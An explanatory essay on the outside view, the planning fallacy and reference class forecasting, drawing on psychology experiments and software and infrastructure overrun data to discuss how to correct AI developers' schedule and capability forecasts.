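# The outside view in forecasting AI timelines, and how accurate AI developers are about their own schedules

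## The outside view, the planning fallacy and three kinds of AI timeline

The outside view is a way of forecasting how long a job will take. The forecaster sets aside the plan for the job, finds out how long similar jobs took, and uses that as a starting estimate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to the idea through a textbook project that ran years late, and that story is still the usual introduction to it.

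In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the curriculum and its textbook. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team met every Friday afternoon for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to privately write down how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

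One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert on curriculum development, and Kahneman asked him how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that all the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was about as short as everyone else's. In an earlier account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, nobody questioned the expert's figures, but the group stopped talking about them. The team finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

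Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's way of forecasting the **inside view**: a forecast built from the details of the case at hand, meaning its plan, its steps and its causes. An **outside view** is a forecast taken from how similar past cases turned out. The **reference class** is the set of past cases chosen for the comparison, here the curriculum teams that Fox remembered. The **base rate** is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here 40% for never finishing. (Some writers use "outside view" more loosely, for example for giving weight to the fact that other people disagree, as *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. That is a different practice and needs different evidence.)

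Fox's own first estimate is an example of the **planning fallacy**, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take despite knowing that similar projects ran late. Someone who gives too early a date because nobody has tried the thing before makes a different error, since they had no similar projects to learn from.

The story is weak evidence, because one man recalled the reference class from memory and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast "surely a fluke". Famous overruns are not much better as evidence. The Sydney Opera House, due in 1963, opened in 1973, and people remember it because it was so late. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, think that lists of such disasters give an unfair picture of how well people predict time. Better evidence would come from a group of ordinary projects, with every prediction written down before the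 outcome was known.

### The thesis study

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The students were in the final semester of an honours thesis course, so the work was important to them and already well advanced. The interviewer asked each student to predict the submission date as accurately as possible, and also to give the dates if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

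| Prediction | Mean predicted days | Mean actual days | Share who finished by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than a third of the students finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case estimate. The averages slightly understate how late the students were, because they cover only the 33 who finished. The other four had still not submitted two semesters after the call.

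Students who predicted later dates did take longer, though, and the correlation between predicted and actual days was 0.77. The estimates ranked the projects quite well but were too early as a group, and a correction might be able to fix that kind of error.

In a further study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students only wanted to look good, or were naming dates they hoped for but did not believe. They told some participants in advance that the researchers would check their predictions against the outcome, but this made no difference. Across both groups, the students were on average 74% certain of finishing their academic assignments by the predicted time, but they did so for only 37% of them. The essay *Planning Fallacy* summarises a later experiment by the same researchers, in which students gave dates by which they thought it 50%, 75% and 99% probable that they would be done. Only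 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

### Why people name dates that are too early

The oldest explanation, from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), is partly about probability. A building is finished on schedule only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and many other things go right. Each disturbance is unlikely, so the planner leaves it out. But suppose there are twenty independent disturbances, each with a 5% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a planner who correctly judges each one unlikely can still get the date wrong. Kahneman and Tversky argue that adding a margin for slippage rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the old one.

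One study suggests that people do plan for the case where all goes well. Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the work and how it would go, and 3% were about possible future problems. Another 7% were about past experience of any sort, nearly all of it with projects that had gone to plan.

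Other work supports the same conclusion. *Planning Fallacy* reports an experiment in which people's realistic "best guess" was indistinguishable from their "best case", although in the thesis study the two differed by about a week. It also describes a study in which researchers asked one group to plan their Christmas shopping in detail, including where, when and how they would do it. That group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who had simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

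Neglect of the past is harder to explain, since most people can remember being late. Buehler and colleagues proposed that people treat each past delay as an exception. They asked students to explain one time they had missed their own predicted date and one time a friend had. Independent raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary than their reasons for a friend's (4.7 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to the one project. A student might say, for example, that a friend was late because he puts things off, but that her own essay was late because the printer broke. The evidence is only suggestive because, as the researchers acknowledged, the students chose which delays to recall and may have picked ones that really were unusual.

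Another explanation for the planning fallacy is that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were, and so make honest predictions from bad data. Friesdorf (2020) reviews this explanation in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* and doubts that it explains much for work that takes days or weeks, but acknowledges that few studies have examined such work. Published forecasts avoid this problem because anyone can look up what the forecaster wrote and when.

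None of these accounts requires an optimistic temperament. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen stress that over-optimistic predictions can have many other sources, including deception and choosing whoever promises the earliest date. Both become important when a date is also a sales pitch.

### What happens when people look back

If neglecting past experience causes the error, reminding people of it should correct the error. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 123 students who had to complete a computer tutorial lasting about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. The computer recorded when they finished, without their knowledge. A control group simply predicted when they would finish. A "recall" group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, then made a prediction after being told to keep that experience in mind. Before predicting, a "recall-relevant"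 group also worked out the date on which they would finish if they behaved as usual and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

Remembering alone did almost nothing to reduce the bias. The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the recall group predicted 5.3 and took 6.3. In the recall-relevant group the bias disappeared, with 7.0 days predicted and 7.0 taken, and 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of the controls. This result is real, and advocates of the outside view like to cite it.

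However, the exercise did not make individual forecasts more accurate on average. The average miss, counting early and late alike, was 1.9 days in the recall-relevant group and 1.8 days in the control group. The exercise had made enough students too pessimistic to balance those who were still too optimistic. Relying more strictly on the past would not have helped either. The students remembered typically finishing about one day before a deadline, but this time they finished several days before, so forecasts copied from their history would have been much too late. For whatever reason, the tutorial was unlike the assignments they compared it with.

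Outsiders did no better in a final study, in which 123 other students each received information about one member of the control group, including that person's own prediction, and forecast when that person would finish. These observers referred to the person's past far more often than the person had (48% against 2%). They predicted 8.5 days on average, but the true figure was 6.8, so they overestimated by more than the students themselves had underestimated. *Planning Fallacy* claims that experienced outsiders are often much more accurate than the people doing the work. That may be true of outsiders who know the field, as Fox did, but these observers were strangers and the experiment does not support the claim.

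More recent work supports the method somewhat more. In two studies with 322 participants, Friesdorf found that people on average knew they finished slightly later than they predicted, but that this knowledge did not make their next prediction less optimistic. She then ran four more studies, with 1,425 participants in all, in which some people made a structured comparison with their own past projects before predicting and others predicted without it. The comparison reduced the optimistic bias in three of the four. People seem to need a procedure for using their record when they predict, even when they already know it.

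### Three kinds of claim about AI

In all of these experiments the question was when one person would finish one piece of work. "AI timelines" covers a good deal more than that. Suppose the head of an AI company makes three statements in October 2026:

- "Our next model will be out by March 2027." This is a **project deadline**, the date by which a developer says its own model or product will be ready.
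- "By the end of 2028, AI will be able to carry out a month-long software project without help." This is a **capability forecast**, a prediction of when AI, whoever builds it, will be able to do a stated thing. Forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work humans do, belong here too.
- "By 2030, half of all large companies will run such systems every day." This is an **adoption forecast**, a prediction of how widely AI will be used or what it will earn by a date.

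An error in one of these does not show an error in another. The company may miss its March date because its chips arrive late or it finds a fault in safety testing, while a competitor reaches the stated capability before 2028. It may also ship on time with a model that falls well short of that capability. If the capability arrives on time, companies may still need years to reorganise their work around it. And a weaker system that is cheap and convenient could spread widely before any system can do the month-long project. A speaker whose predicted dates are too early on all three may well be optimistic in general, but showing this would require a separate record for each.

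The planning fallacy is about one's own project, so it applies most directly to project deadlines. A researcher forecasting the whole field's progress is closer to the observers in the last experiment, who erred on the late side. A company head forecasting the field is partly an observer and partly an insider forecasting their own work. So the experiments give a reason to expect late products, but no clear reason to expect capability forecasts to be too early or too late.

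An outside view also needs something to compare AI with. Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasting problems were essentially unique, such as predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. For these, they wrote, an expert has little to go on except the details of the case. Human-level AI seems to be a similar problem. But they also noticed that changing the units can make projects easier to compare. Development projects in different technologies have little in common in absolute cost, but are much more alike in the percentage by which they exceed their budgets.

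The same move works for time. The **overrun ratio** is the actual duration divided by the estimated duration, both counted from the day of the estimate. A ratio of 1 is on time and 2 is twice as long. For the textbook and for the average of the finished theses it comes to:

8 years ÷ 2 years = 4.0  
55.5 days ÷ 33.9 days ≈ 1.6

The ratio depends on the starting day. Kahneman's team had already worked for a year when its members wrote down their estimates. Counting that year in both figures would lower the ratio to 9 ÷ 3 = 3, though the delay would be the same. The four students who had not submitted are **open cases**, meaning that the deadline has passed with nothing delivered, so only a lower bound on the ratio is known. Leaving out such cases makes any group of forecasters look more punctual than it was.

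For AI this leaves two questions. Are the dates that people give too early, and does comparison with past cases make them more accurate? These questions need separate answers, because in the tutorial experiment the comparison removed all of the bias, but the typical forecast still missed by about two days.

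## How a reference class corrects an estimated date

A planner who knows that similar projects ran late still has to work out how far to move the date. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step calculation for this in *Intuitive Prediction*. It keeps the planner's own estimate and corrects it, because they thought that expert intuition holds useful information but goes wrong in predictable ways.

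### Five steps and a formula

Kahneman and Tversky describe a publisher who has to guess how many copies a new book will sell. He begins by choosing a reference class, which could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the most data but includes books with little in common. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

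The publisher then finds out how sales vary within the class, such as the average and the share of books that sell more than 15,000 copies. Next he makes an intuitive estimate for the book. People usually match the estimate to how impressed they are, so an editor who says that only one manuscript in twenty has impressed him more will predict sales in the top 5%. That would be right only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly.

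The fourth step is to judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, as measured by the correlation r. It is 0 if the estimates carry no information about the outcomes and 1 if the two line up exactly. It is best calculated from a record of past estimates and results. Without one, the publisher can ask himself how often he would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If he thinks he would be right 80% of the time, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 is a rough substitute for r. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people may set this figure too high because they remember the times when a strong first impression proved right.

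The last step moves the estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class mean + r × (estimate − class mean)

If the publisher expects 12,000 copies, books in the class sell 4,000 on average and r is 0.6, this gives:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

When r = 0, the second term is zero, so every book gets the class average no matter how much the publisher likes it. When r = 1, the original estimate doesn't change.

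This correction is easy to apply backwards. The textbook chapter *The outside view* quotes a later version by Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), in which a studio executive expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and r is again 0.6. They start at $95 million and move 60% of the way to the average, which gives $62 million. The original formula starts at the average and moves 60% of the way to the executive's estimate, which gives $73 million. Under the 2003 method, an executive whose predictions were perfectly reliable (r = 1) would have to ignore their own estimate and forecast $40 million.

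The correlation also determines how uncertain the corrected estimate is. Under standard assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. If r is 0.4, the range is 92% as wide, so the details of the case barely narrow it. Even with the thesis study's correlation of 0.77, it would be 64% as wide.

An expert might object that a forecast made this way will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but answered that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, which is usually not worthwhile. It may be worthwhile if missing an exceptional case would have very serious consequences.

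When applied to dates, the formula can also leave most of a shared delay uncorrected. Thesis students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. For a student who made the average prediction, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days. But if predictions and outcomes lie roughly along a straight line, that student would have taken about 55 days. The correlation, r, measures how well the estimates separate short projects from long ones, and a delay that all the projects share does not affect it. If every project took exactly twice as long as planned, r would be 1 and the formula would correct nothing.

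The solution is to forecast the overrun ratio instead of the number of days. The class mean is then the average overrun ratio, and a planner who trusts the plan is in effect predicting a ratio of 1. If planners cannot tell in advance which projects will run late, r is 0 and the corrected duration is the estimated duration multiplied by the class average.

### Reading an uplift from past overruns

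The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure for public works called **reference class forecasting**. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the forecaster finds a class of similar finished projects, establishes the distribution of their overruns and reads off where the new project is likely to fall. The planner then adds a percentage, called an **uplift**, to the estimate. The size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the client will accept.

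Flyvbjerg used 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels as reference classes for the UK Department for Transport. His figures are for cost, but the procedure is the same for time. Half of the road projects overran their budgets by no more than 15%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A client who accepts a 50% risk of an overrun therefore adds 15% to the budget of a new road, and one who accepts only a 20% risk adds 32%. For rail, the client adds 40% or 57% at the same two risk levels. For computer systems, the department had only a range of 10% to 200% from an earlier consultancy report, not a distribution.

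Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level only for investors who fund many projects and can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another, or who are willing to take a high risk. He recommends a higher level for someone with a single project and no further money. He allows managers a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate better than the people whose projects make up the class.

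The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was in Edinburgh in October 2004. The promoters of a tram line had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts to the base cost. It estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and that £400 million would have an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg calls this a more reliable estimate, but the final cost was not yet known when he wrote.

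### A worked example for a date

Suppose a team estimates 12 months for a project, and the overrun ratios in its reference class follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape is convenient for durations because no ratio can fall below zero but a few can be very large. Let the median ratio be 1.3 and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithms, be 0.5. These inputs are hypothetical.

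Median: 12 × 1.3 = 15.6 months  
Mean: 15.6 × e^(0.5² ÷ 2) ≈ 17.7 months  
Date met with 80% probability: 15.6 × e^(0.842 × 0.5) ≈ 23.8 months  
Chance of finishing within 12 months: Φ(ln(1 ÷ 1.3) ÷ 0.5) ≈ 30%

Here 0.842 is the point on the standard bell curve below which 80% of cases fall, and Φ is the share of cases below a given point. The mean is later than the median because a few projects are very late.

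So there is no single corrected date. Someone who wants a date that the team is as likely to beat as to miss should take 15.6 months, and someone who has to promise delivery to a customer might prefer 23.8. The spread affects the second date strongly and the first not at all:

| Sigma | Median (months) | Mean (months) | 80% date (months) | Chance of meeting 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.6 | 16.1 | 19.3 | 15% |
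| 0.5 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 15.6 | 25.7 | 36.2 | 40% |

A wider spread also makes meeting the original date more likely, because it means more very early finishes as well as more very late ones.

The forecast also changes as time passes. If the team hasn't delivered by the end of month 12, we can rule out the 30% of cases in which it would have finished by then. With sigma at 0.5, the median of the remaining cases is about 18.9 months, so on its planned finish date the team should expect to need almost seven more months.

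### Does the correction make forecasts more accurate?

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Researchers have since tested versions of it on projects, investments and political forecasts, with mostly favourable results.

The most relevant tests for dates use project records. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two standard ones on data from real projects. Monte Carlo simulation runs through a plan many times with random variations in each task, and earned value management projects the outcome from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

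In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam drew on interviews with 76 project managers about which properties make two projects similar, then tested the six best properties on 52 real projects. In their preliminary results, correcting forecasts with a reference class improved time forecasts by 4.3 percentage points on average and cost forecasts by 2.6. Classes of projects that shared one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 points, while classes that shared five improved them by 6.9. These gains are modest, and sorting 52 projects by five properties must leave some very small classes.

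The researchers also tried a version of the uplift that accounted for the variance within the class. This made time forecasts 6.4 points worse than no correction, and they suspect it made the forecasts too pessimistic. Likewise, in the worked example, the 80% date of 23.8 months may be a sensible date to promise, but as a best guess it would usually be much too late.

The evidence from investing is harder to interpret. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class worked better for private-equity decisions than a few analogies familiar to the investor. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Investors first forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path step by step, and their median forecast was about 50%. When they compared the investment with categories of similar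 ones, they saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. According to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, they then lowered their projections sharply. Neither account includes what the investments eventually earned. The drop is good evidence that the first forecasts were inconsistent with what the investors knew, but it does not establish that the revised forecasts were accurate.

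In a second test, on film revenues, Lovallo and colleagues combined a reference class with a measure of how similar each past case was to the new film, and this method forecast better than regression models. But a regression on past films also forecasts from past cases, so the result is better evidence about how to use past cases than about whether to use them.

The best-controlled evidence comes from four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year forecasters could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and gave probabilities that they could revise at any time. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or no training. The training lasted less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to look for comparison classes and base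 rates.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Forecasters who took an hour of training scored 6 to 11% better than the control group, a good result for so short a course. But the course also covered averaging several estimates, updating on new evidence and common biases, so comparison classes may account for only part of the improvement. Chang and colleagues call for further work to find out which parts helped. Each tournament lasted less than a year, so the results don't show how well the training would work for forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

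*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the introduction of reference class forecasting. The UK, which used the method, exceeded its target probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while the US fell short by 17%.

This is encouraging, but nobody assigned the method to projects at random, and the two countries differ in other ways. A smaller overrun also doesn't prove that the forecast was better. Flyvbjerg warns that contractors may spend a reserve because it is there. If they do, the larger budget looks accurate partly because it raised the cost. Similarly, a generous deadline could look accurate partly because it slowed the work.

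### The critics and Flyvbjerg's reply

By contrast, *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (Themsen, 2019) argues that reference class forecasting does not make cost estimates for very large public projects more accurate. This may contradict the infrastructure study less than it seems to, because an uplift can remove the average error across a hundred projects and still leave the estimate for any one of them far off. *Reference class forecasting*, a recent review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, treats the method's validity and limits as open questions, although more governments and firms now use it.

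Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, dispute the explanation behind the method. They think Flyvbjerg attributes overruns too much to planners' bias and too little to the projects themselves, since clients change what they want and complex work reveals problems that nobody could price at the start. They also object that the size of an overrun depends on which early budget is used as the baseline. Flyvbjerg and several co-authors replied that changes of scope and complexity do occur, but that the root cause is the bias that leads planners to underestimate them. They also accused the two critics of bad practice in measuring overruns, and said researchers should keep to a consistent baseline and include all valid data.

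A forecaster can usually correct a date without settling why past projects ran late. If clients kept changing the scope of those projects, the resulting delays are already in the distribution of overruns. The cause matters when a team claims that its own project is different. A team with a fixed specification can reasonably expect a smaller overrun if scope changes caused the earlier ones, but not if biased planning did.

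The criticism about baselines is stronger. Flyvbjerg's uplifts apply to budgets at the time of the decision to build, and the Edinburgh tram line had not reached that stage. Ove Arup noted that its corrected figures were therefore probably still too low. A forecaster would have the same problem if they took an overrun ratio from software estimates made after the design was complete and applied it to a date announced before any design existed.

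Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate underestimation, and he thinks the method will do little about the latter unless someone penalizes the forecasters for being wrong. Cities that compete for national transport funds, for example, have no use for a better forecast if they know that a realistic budget would lose. An outsider can still apply the correction, as Ove Arup did, as long as the record of past estimates is public.

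### What the method needs

The record must contain enough finished cases. Suppose the true sigma is 0.5 and a forecaster finds a median ratio of about 1.3 in ten independent past projects. For a project planned to take 12 months, the 95% range for the true median then runs from about 11.4 to 21.3 months, so the forecaster could not rule out that such projects typically finish on time. With a hundred projects, the range shrinks to about 14.1 to 17.2 months. Estimating extreme delays takes even more data, because few projects have them. The worst tenth of Flyvbjerg's 34 bridges and tunnels, for example, is only three or four projects.

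The record should include abandoned projects too. If teams give up on one project in five, and the lognormal distribution describes only the others, the chance of delivery by month 23.8 falls from 80% to 64%. In Kahneman's example of a team writing a textbook, about 40% of comparable teams gave up, so no uplift to the schedule would have raised the chance of success above 60%.

The estimates must also have been written down before the outcome was known. People who reconstruct an old schedule from memory may adjust it to fit what happened. A company that revises its target every few months can also look punctual if only the last revision is counted.

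Finally, the process that produced the past cases must still be at work. Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters give well-calibrated ranges for the next day's temperature, and thought this was because the same patterns recur and the forecasters soon learn the outcome. Projects built on new technology are much further from these conditions. Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable class is harder to find for such projects, though he thinks most projects are new only to the people running them and use technology that others already know well.

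Even a new technology can have a useful reference class. Lovallo and Kahneman discuss a manager who wants to build a chemical plant with a new processing method. Other kinds of chemical plant that were also the first to use a new process may be a better guide than the seemingly obvious class, existing plants that make the same chemical. The choice of reference class is much more contested for AI.

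The ratio of actual to planned time also depends on how people make their estimates. If a team learns that its projects take 1.3 times as long as planned and starts adding 30% to its schedules, the old ratio no longer applies to the new schedules. A forecaster who did not know about the change would add the 30% again and turn an original plan of 12 months into a forecast of 20.3 months, when the record supports 15.6.

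## How late software and research projects finish

Building a new AI system is partly a software project and partly a research project, so people most often propose these as reference classes. Researchers have measured software overruns since the 1980s, but most of their figures are for cost overruns, and forecasting a date requires figures for schedule overruns.

### Cost, effort and schedule

Cost is the money spent on a project, effort is the total working time, and schedule is the calendar time. Suppose four people plan to finish a program in six months, which is 24 person-months of effort. If the work turns out to need 48 person-months and the manager immediately doubles the team, effort has an overrun ratio of 2, but the program may still be ready on time. If the original team instead does other work for three months while waiting for a supplier, the schedule overruns by half with no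 overrun in effort.

In real projects, too, the size of the overrun depends on what is measured. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists an earlier survey of 89 in-house software projects with average overruns of 10% on cost, 16% on effort and 23% on schedule. Extending the planned schedules by 10%, the average cost overrun, would have removed less than half of the average delay.

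It is also often unclear what an estimate was meant to predict. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* that textbooks and research papers often use "effort estimate" without saying whether they mean the most likely effort, the planned effort or the budgeted effort. If a manager expects a job to take 100 days and budgets 120, and it takes 110, the job is 10% over the expected effort but 8% under budget.

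### What surveys of software projects found

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) summarizes ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. It concludes that 60 to 80% of software projects overran on effort, schedule or both, and that the average overrun on cost and effort was probably 30 to 40%. InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* also gives an average overrun of about 30%, and reports that estimation accuracy has changed little since the 1980s.

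Only one survey in the review's comparison measured how far schedules slipped. In that survey, Jenkins and colleagues interviewed managers at 23 large American organisations about 72 projects, which took 10.5 months on average. The schedule overrun was 22%, and 65% of the projects finished late while 4% finished early. An overrun of that size is fairly mild, since a 12-month plan would take less than 15 months.

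These surveys have serious weaknesses. None used a random sample, and reported response rates ranged from 22% to 51%. Most relied on questionnaires filled in by managers, who may understate their overruns and blame customers for the rest. In one survey, respondents attributed late schedules to optimistic planning (44%) and major changes in the specification (36%), but Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that some "optimistic" estimates were realistic until management lowered them.

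The surveys differ on whether larger projects overrun more often. In a Dutch survey, 55% of very large projects (above 200 person-months) overran by more than 10%, compared with 28% of all projects. Jenkins and colleagues found overruns equally common in small, medium and large projects.

The development method may matter too. *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns* (Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, 2005) compared 42 projects, some developed in flexible stages and others in a fixed sequence. The average effort overrun was 9% for flexible projects and 29% for sequential ones. Schedule overruns were closer, at 10% and 15%. Flexible development therefore seems to reduce effort overruns more than schedule overruns, although 42 projects are too few to be sure.

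### Why researchers dispute the CHAOS figures

The most famous figure on software overruns, an average cost overrun of 189%, is much higher than any of these. It comes from the CHAOS report, published in 1994 by the Standish Group, an American consultancy. Governments and researchers repeated it widely. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), Jørgensen and Moløkken admit that they had used it uncritically themselves, and give several reasons to doubt it.

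The most basic problem with the Standish Group's 189% figure is that nobody outside the group knows what it measures. In its publications, the group has described it both as the average cost overrun and as the average cost relative to the estimate, which would make the overrun 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's distribution and got about 89%. They also sampled 50 web pages that cited the result and found the two readings almost equally common.

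The figure also leaves out successful projects. It covers "challenged" projects, which missed their budget, schedule or specification, and one description adds cancelled projects with no explanation of how to calculate their overruns. Standish classed only 16% of projects as successful, so leaving them out explains little of the gap between its figure and the others. The way Standish chose projects could explain more. According to a later edition of the report, it asked a random sample of IT executives to share "failure stories". The questionnaire may also have lacked a category for projects that came in under budget. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked about the method, Standish replied that explaining it would be like giving its business away.

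Later CHAOS reports gave average overruns of 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998, 45% for 2000 and 43% for 2002. The industry is unlikely to have improved that quickly, particularly since other surveys found overruns of about a third as early as 1984. One project spent about two and a half times its budget, and a report on its performance called this not that bad because the overrun was below the inflated early CHAOS figure, which it treated as the "industry average".

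*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) tested Standish's definitions on 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects. The resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in those organisations. Eveleens and Verhoef object that Standish averages forecasts with unknown and different biases. If one company habitually pads its forecasts and another sets them too low, their combined success rate is a poor measure of how well either one forecasts. They also argue that managing by Standish's definitions corrupts good estimating, since a manager can look successful by padding every forecast.

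These objections discredit the CHAOS average. They do not show that extreme overruns are rare, and larger samples have since found plenty of them.

### What a few extreme projects do to the average

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared the budgets and results of 1,471 IT projects, 92% of them from public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, close to the figures in the earlier surveys, but few projects were near that average. One in six overran its budget by 200% on average. Those projects alone would raise the overall average by 33 percentage points, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

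The same one in six projects cost three times as much as planned and overran their schedules by almost 70%. A forecaster who applied the cost ratio to a 12-month plan would predict 36 months, but the schedule overruns support a forecast of about 20.

The 2022 paper by Flyvbjerg and his colleagues covered a larger sample of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with full cost data for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and underruns were about as common as overruns, but the mean was 1.8. In the most extreme case, a small change to a workflow system was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times its estimate. This project alone raises the mean of the whole sample by 0.06, and it would raise the mean of a 100-project sample by 2.8.

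Statisticians call such a distribution **heavy-tailed**: very large values are rare, but common enough to have a strong effect on the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a **power law** described the large cost overruns better than a lognormal curve did. Under a power law, the share of cases above any level x, among those already above a starting point x₀, is:

(x ÷ x₀)^−(α − 1)

A lower α means a heavier tail. For cost, the best fit had x₀ = 2.0 and α = 2.3. This fit implies that (5 ÷ 2)^−1.3, or about 30%, of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate cost more than five times their estimate. The average ratio of actual to estimated cost in this tail is x₀ × (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2), or about 8.7. The tail contains 495 of the 4,677 projects, roughly a tenth of the sample, but accounts for about half of the overall mean ratio.

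If α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the sample average tends to rise as larger samples include worse cases. The researchers got values below 2 when they started the tail anywhere between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports newer figures from Flyvbjerg and Gardner. In these, 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and the average overrun among those projects was 447%. The share of very bad projects is about the same as in 2011, but their average overrun is more than twice as large. The samples and definitions differ, but averages from a heavy-tailed distribution would be unstable even if they matched.

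Flyvbjerg calls the tendency of the worst overruns to keep getting worse "regression to the tail" and concludes, in IT University of Copenhagen's *Flyvbjerg*, that IT projects are impossible to predict. That conclusion is too strong for someone who only wants a date with an even chance of being met. The median overrun gives such a date, and it barely changes when the worst project gets worse, even if the mean becomes unusable.

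Delays have a thinner tail than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the fitted power law starts at 1.08 times the planned duration and has an α of 3.3. It implies that, among projects that took more than twice as long as planned, about 12% took more than five times as long as planned. The lognormal curve in the earlier worked example, with a sigma of 0.5, would imply only 2%. A planner who used that curve could get the typical delay right and still badly underestimate the chance of an extreme one.

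The evidence for a power law is weaker for time than for cost, because the schedule test only failed to rule out a power law. Little studied 106 software projects at one company and concluded that their delays fitted a lognormal curve. On average the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the slowest took about 6.7 times as long. A hundred projects are too few to show which curve describes the longest delays.

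Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found in *Overspend?* that each additional year of duration raised the average cost risk of public-sector IT projects by 4.2 percentage points. The larger 2022 sample showed no significant difference in cost overruns between short, medium and long projects, so the 2013 finding may not generalise.

### Unsolved problems and abandoned projects

Many of these IT projects installed or adapted kinds of systems other organisations already used. A research project may depend on something nobody yet knows how to do, so its dates are probably less reliable.

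The classic evidence comes from weapons development programmes. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1959), Andrew Marshall and William Meckling of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that early estimates were strongly biased toward optimism and that the size of their errors varied widely. Estimates improved as development went on, and were better for modest technical advances than for ambitious ones. Keith Norris and Edwin Mansfield also found that industrial research and development projects tended to take longer than planned.

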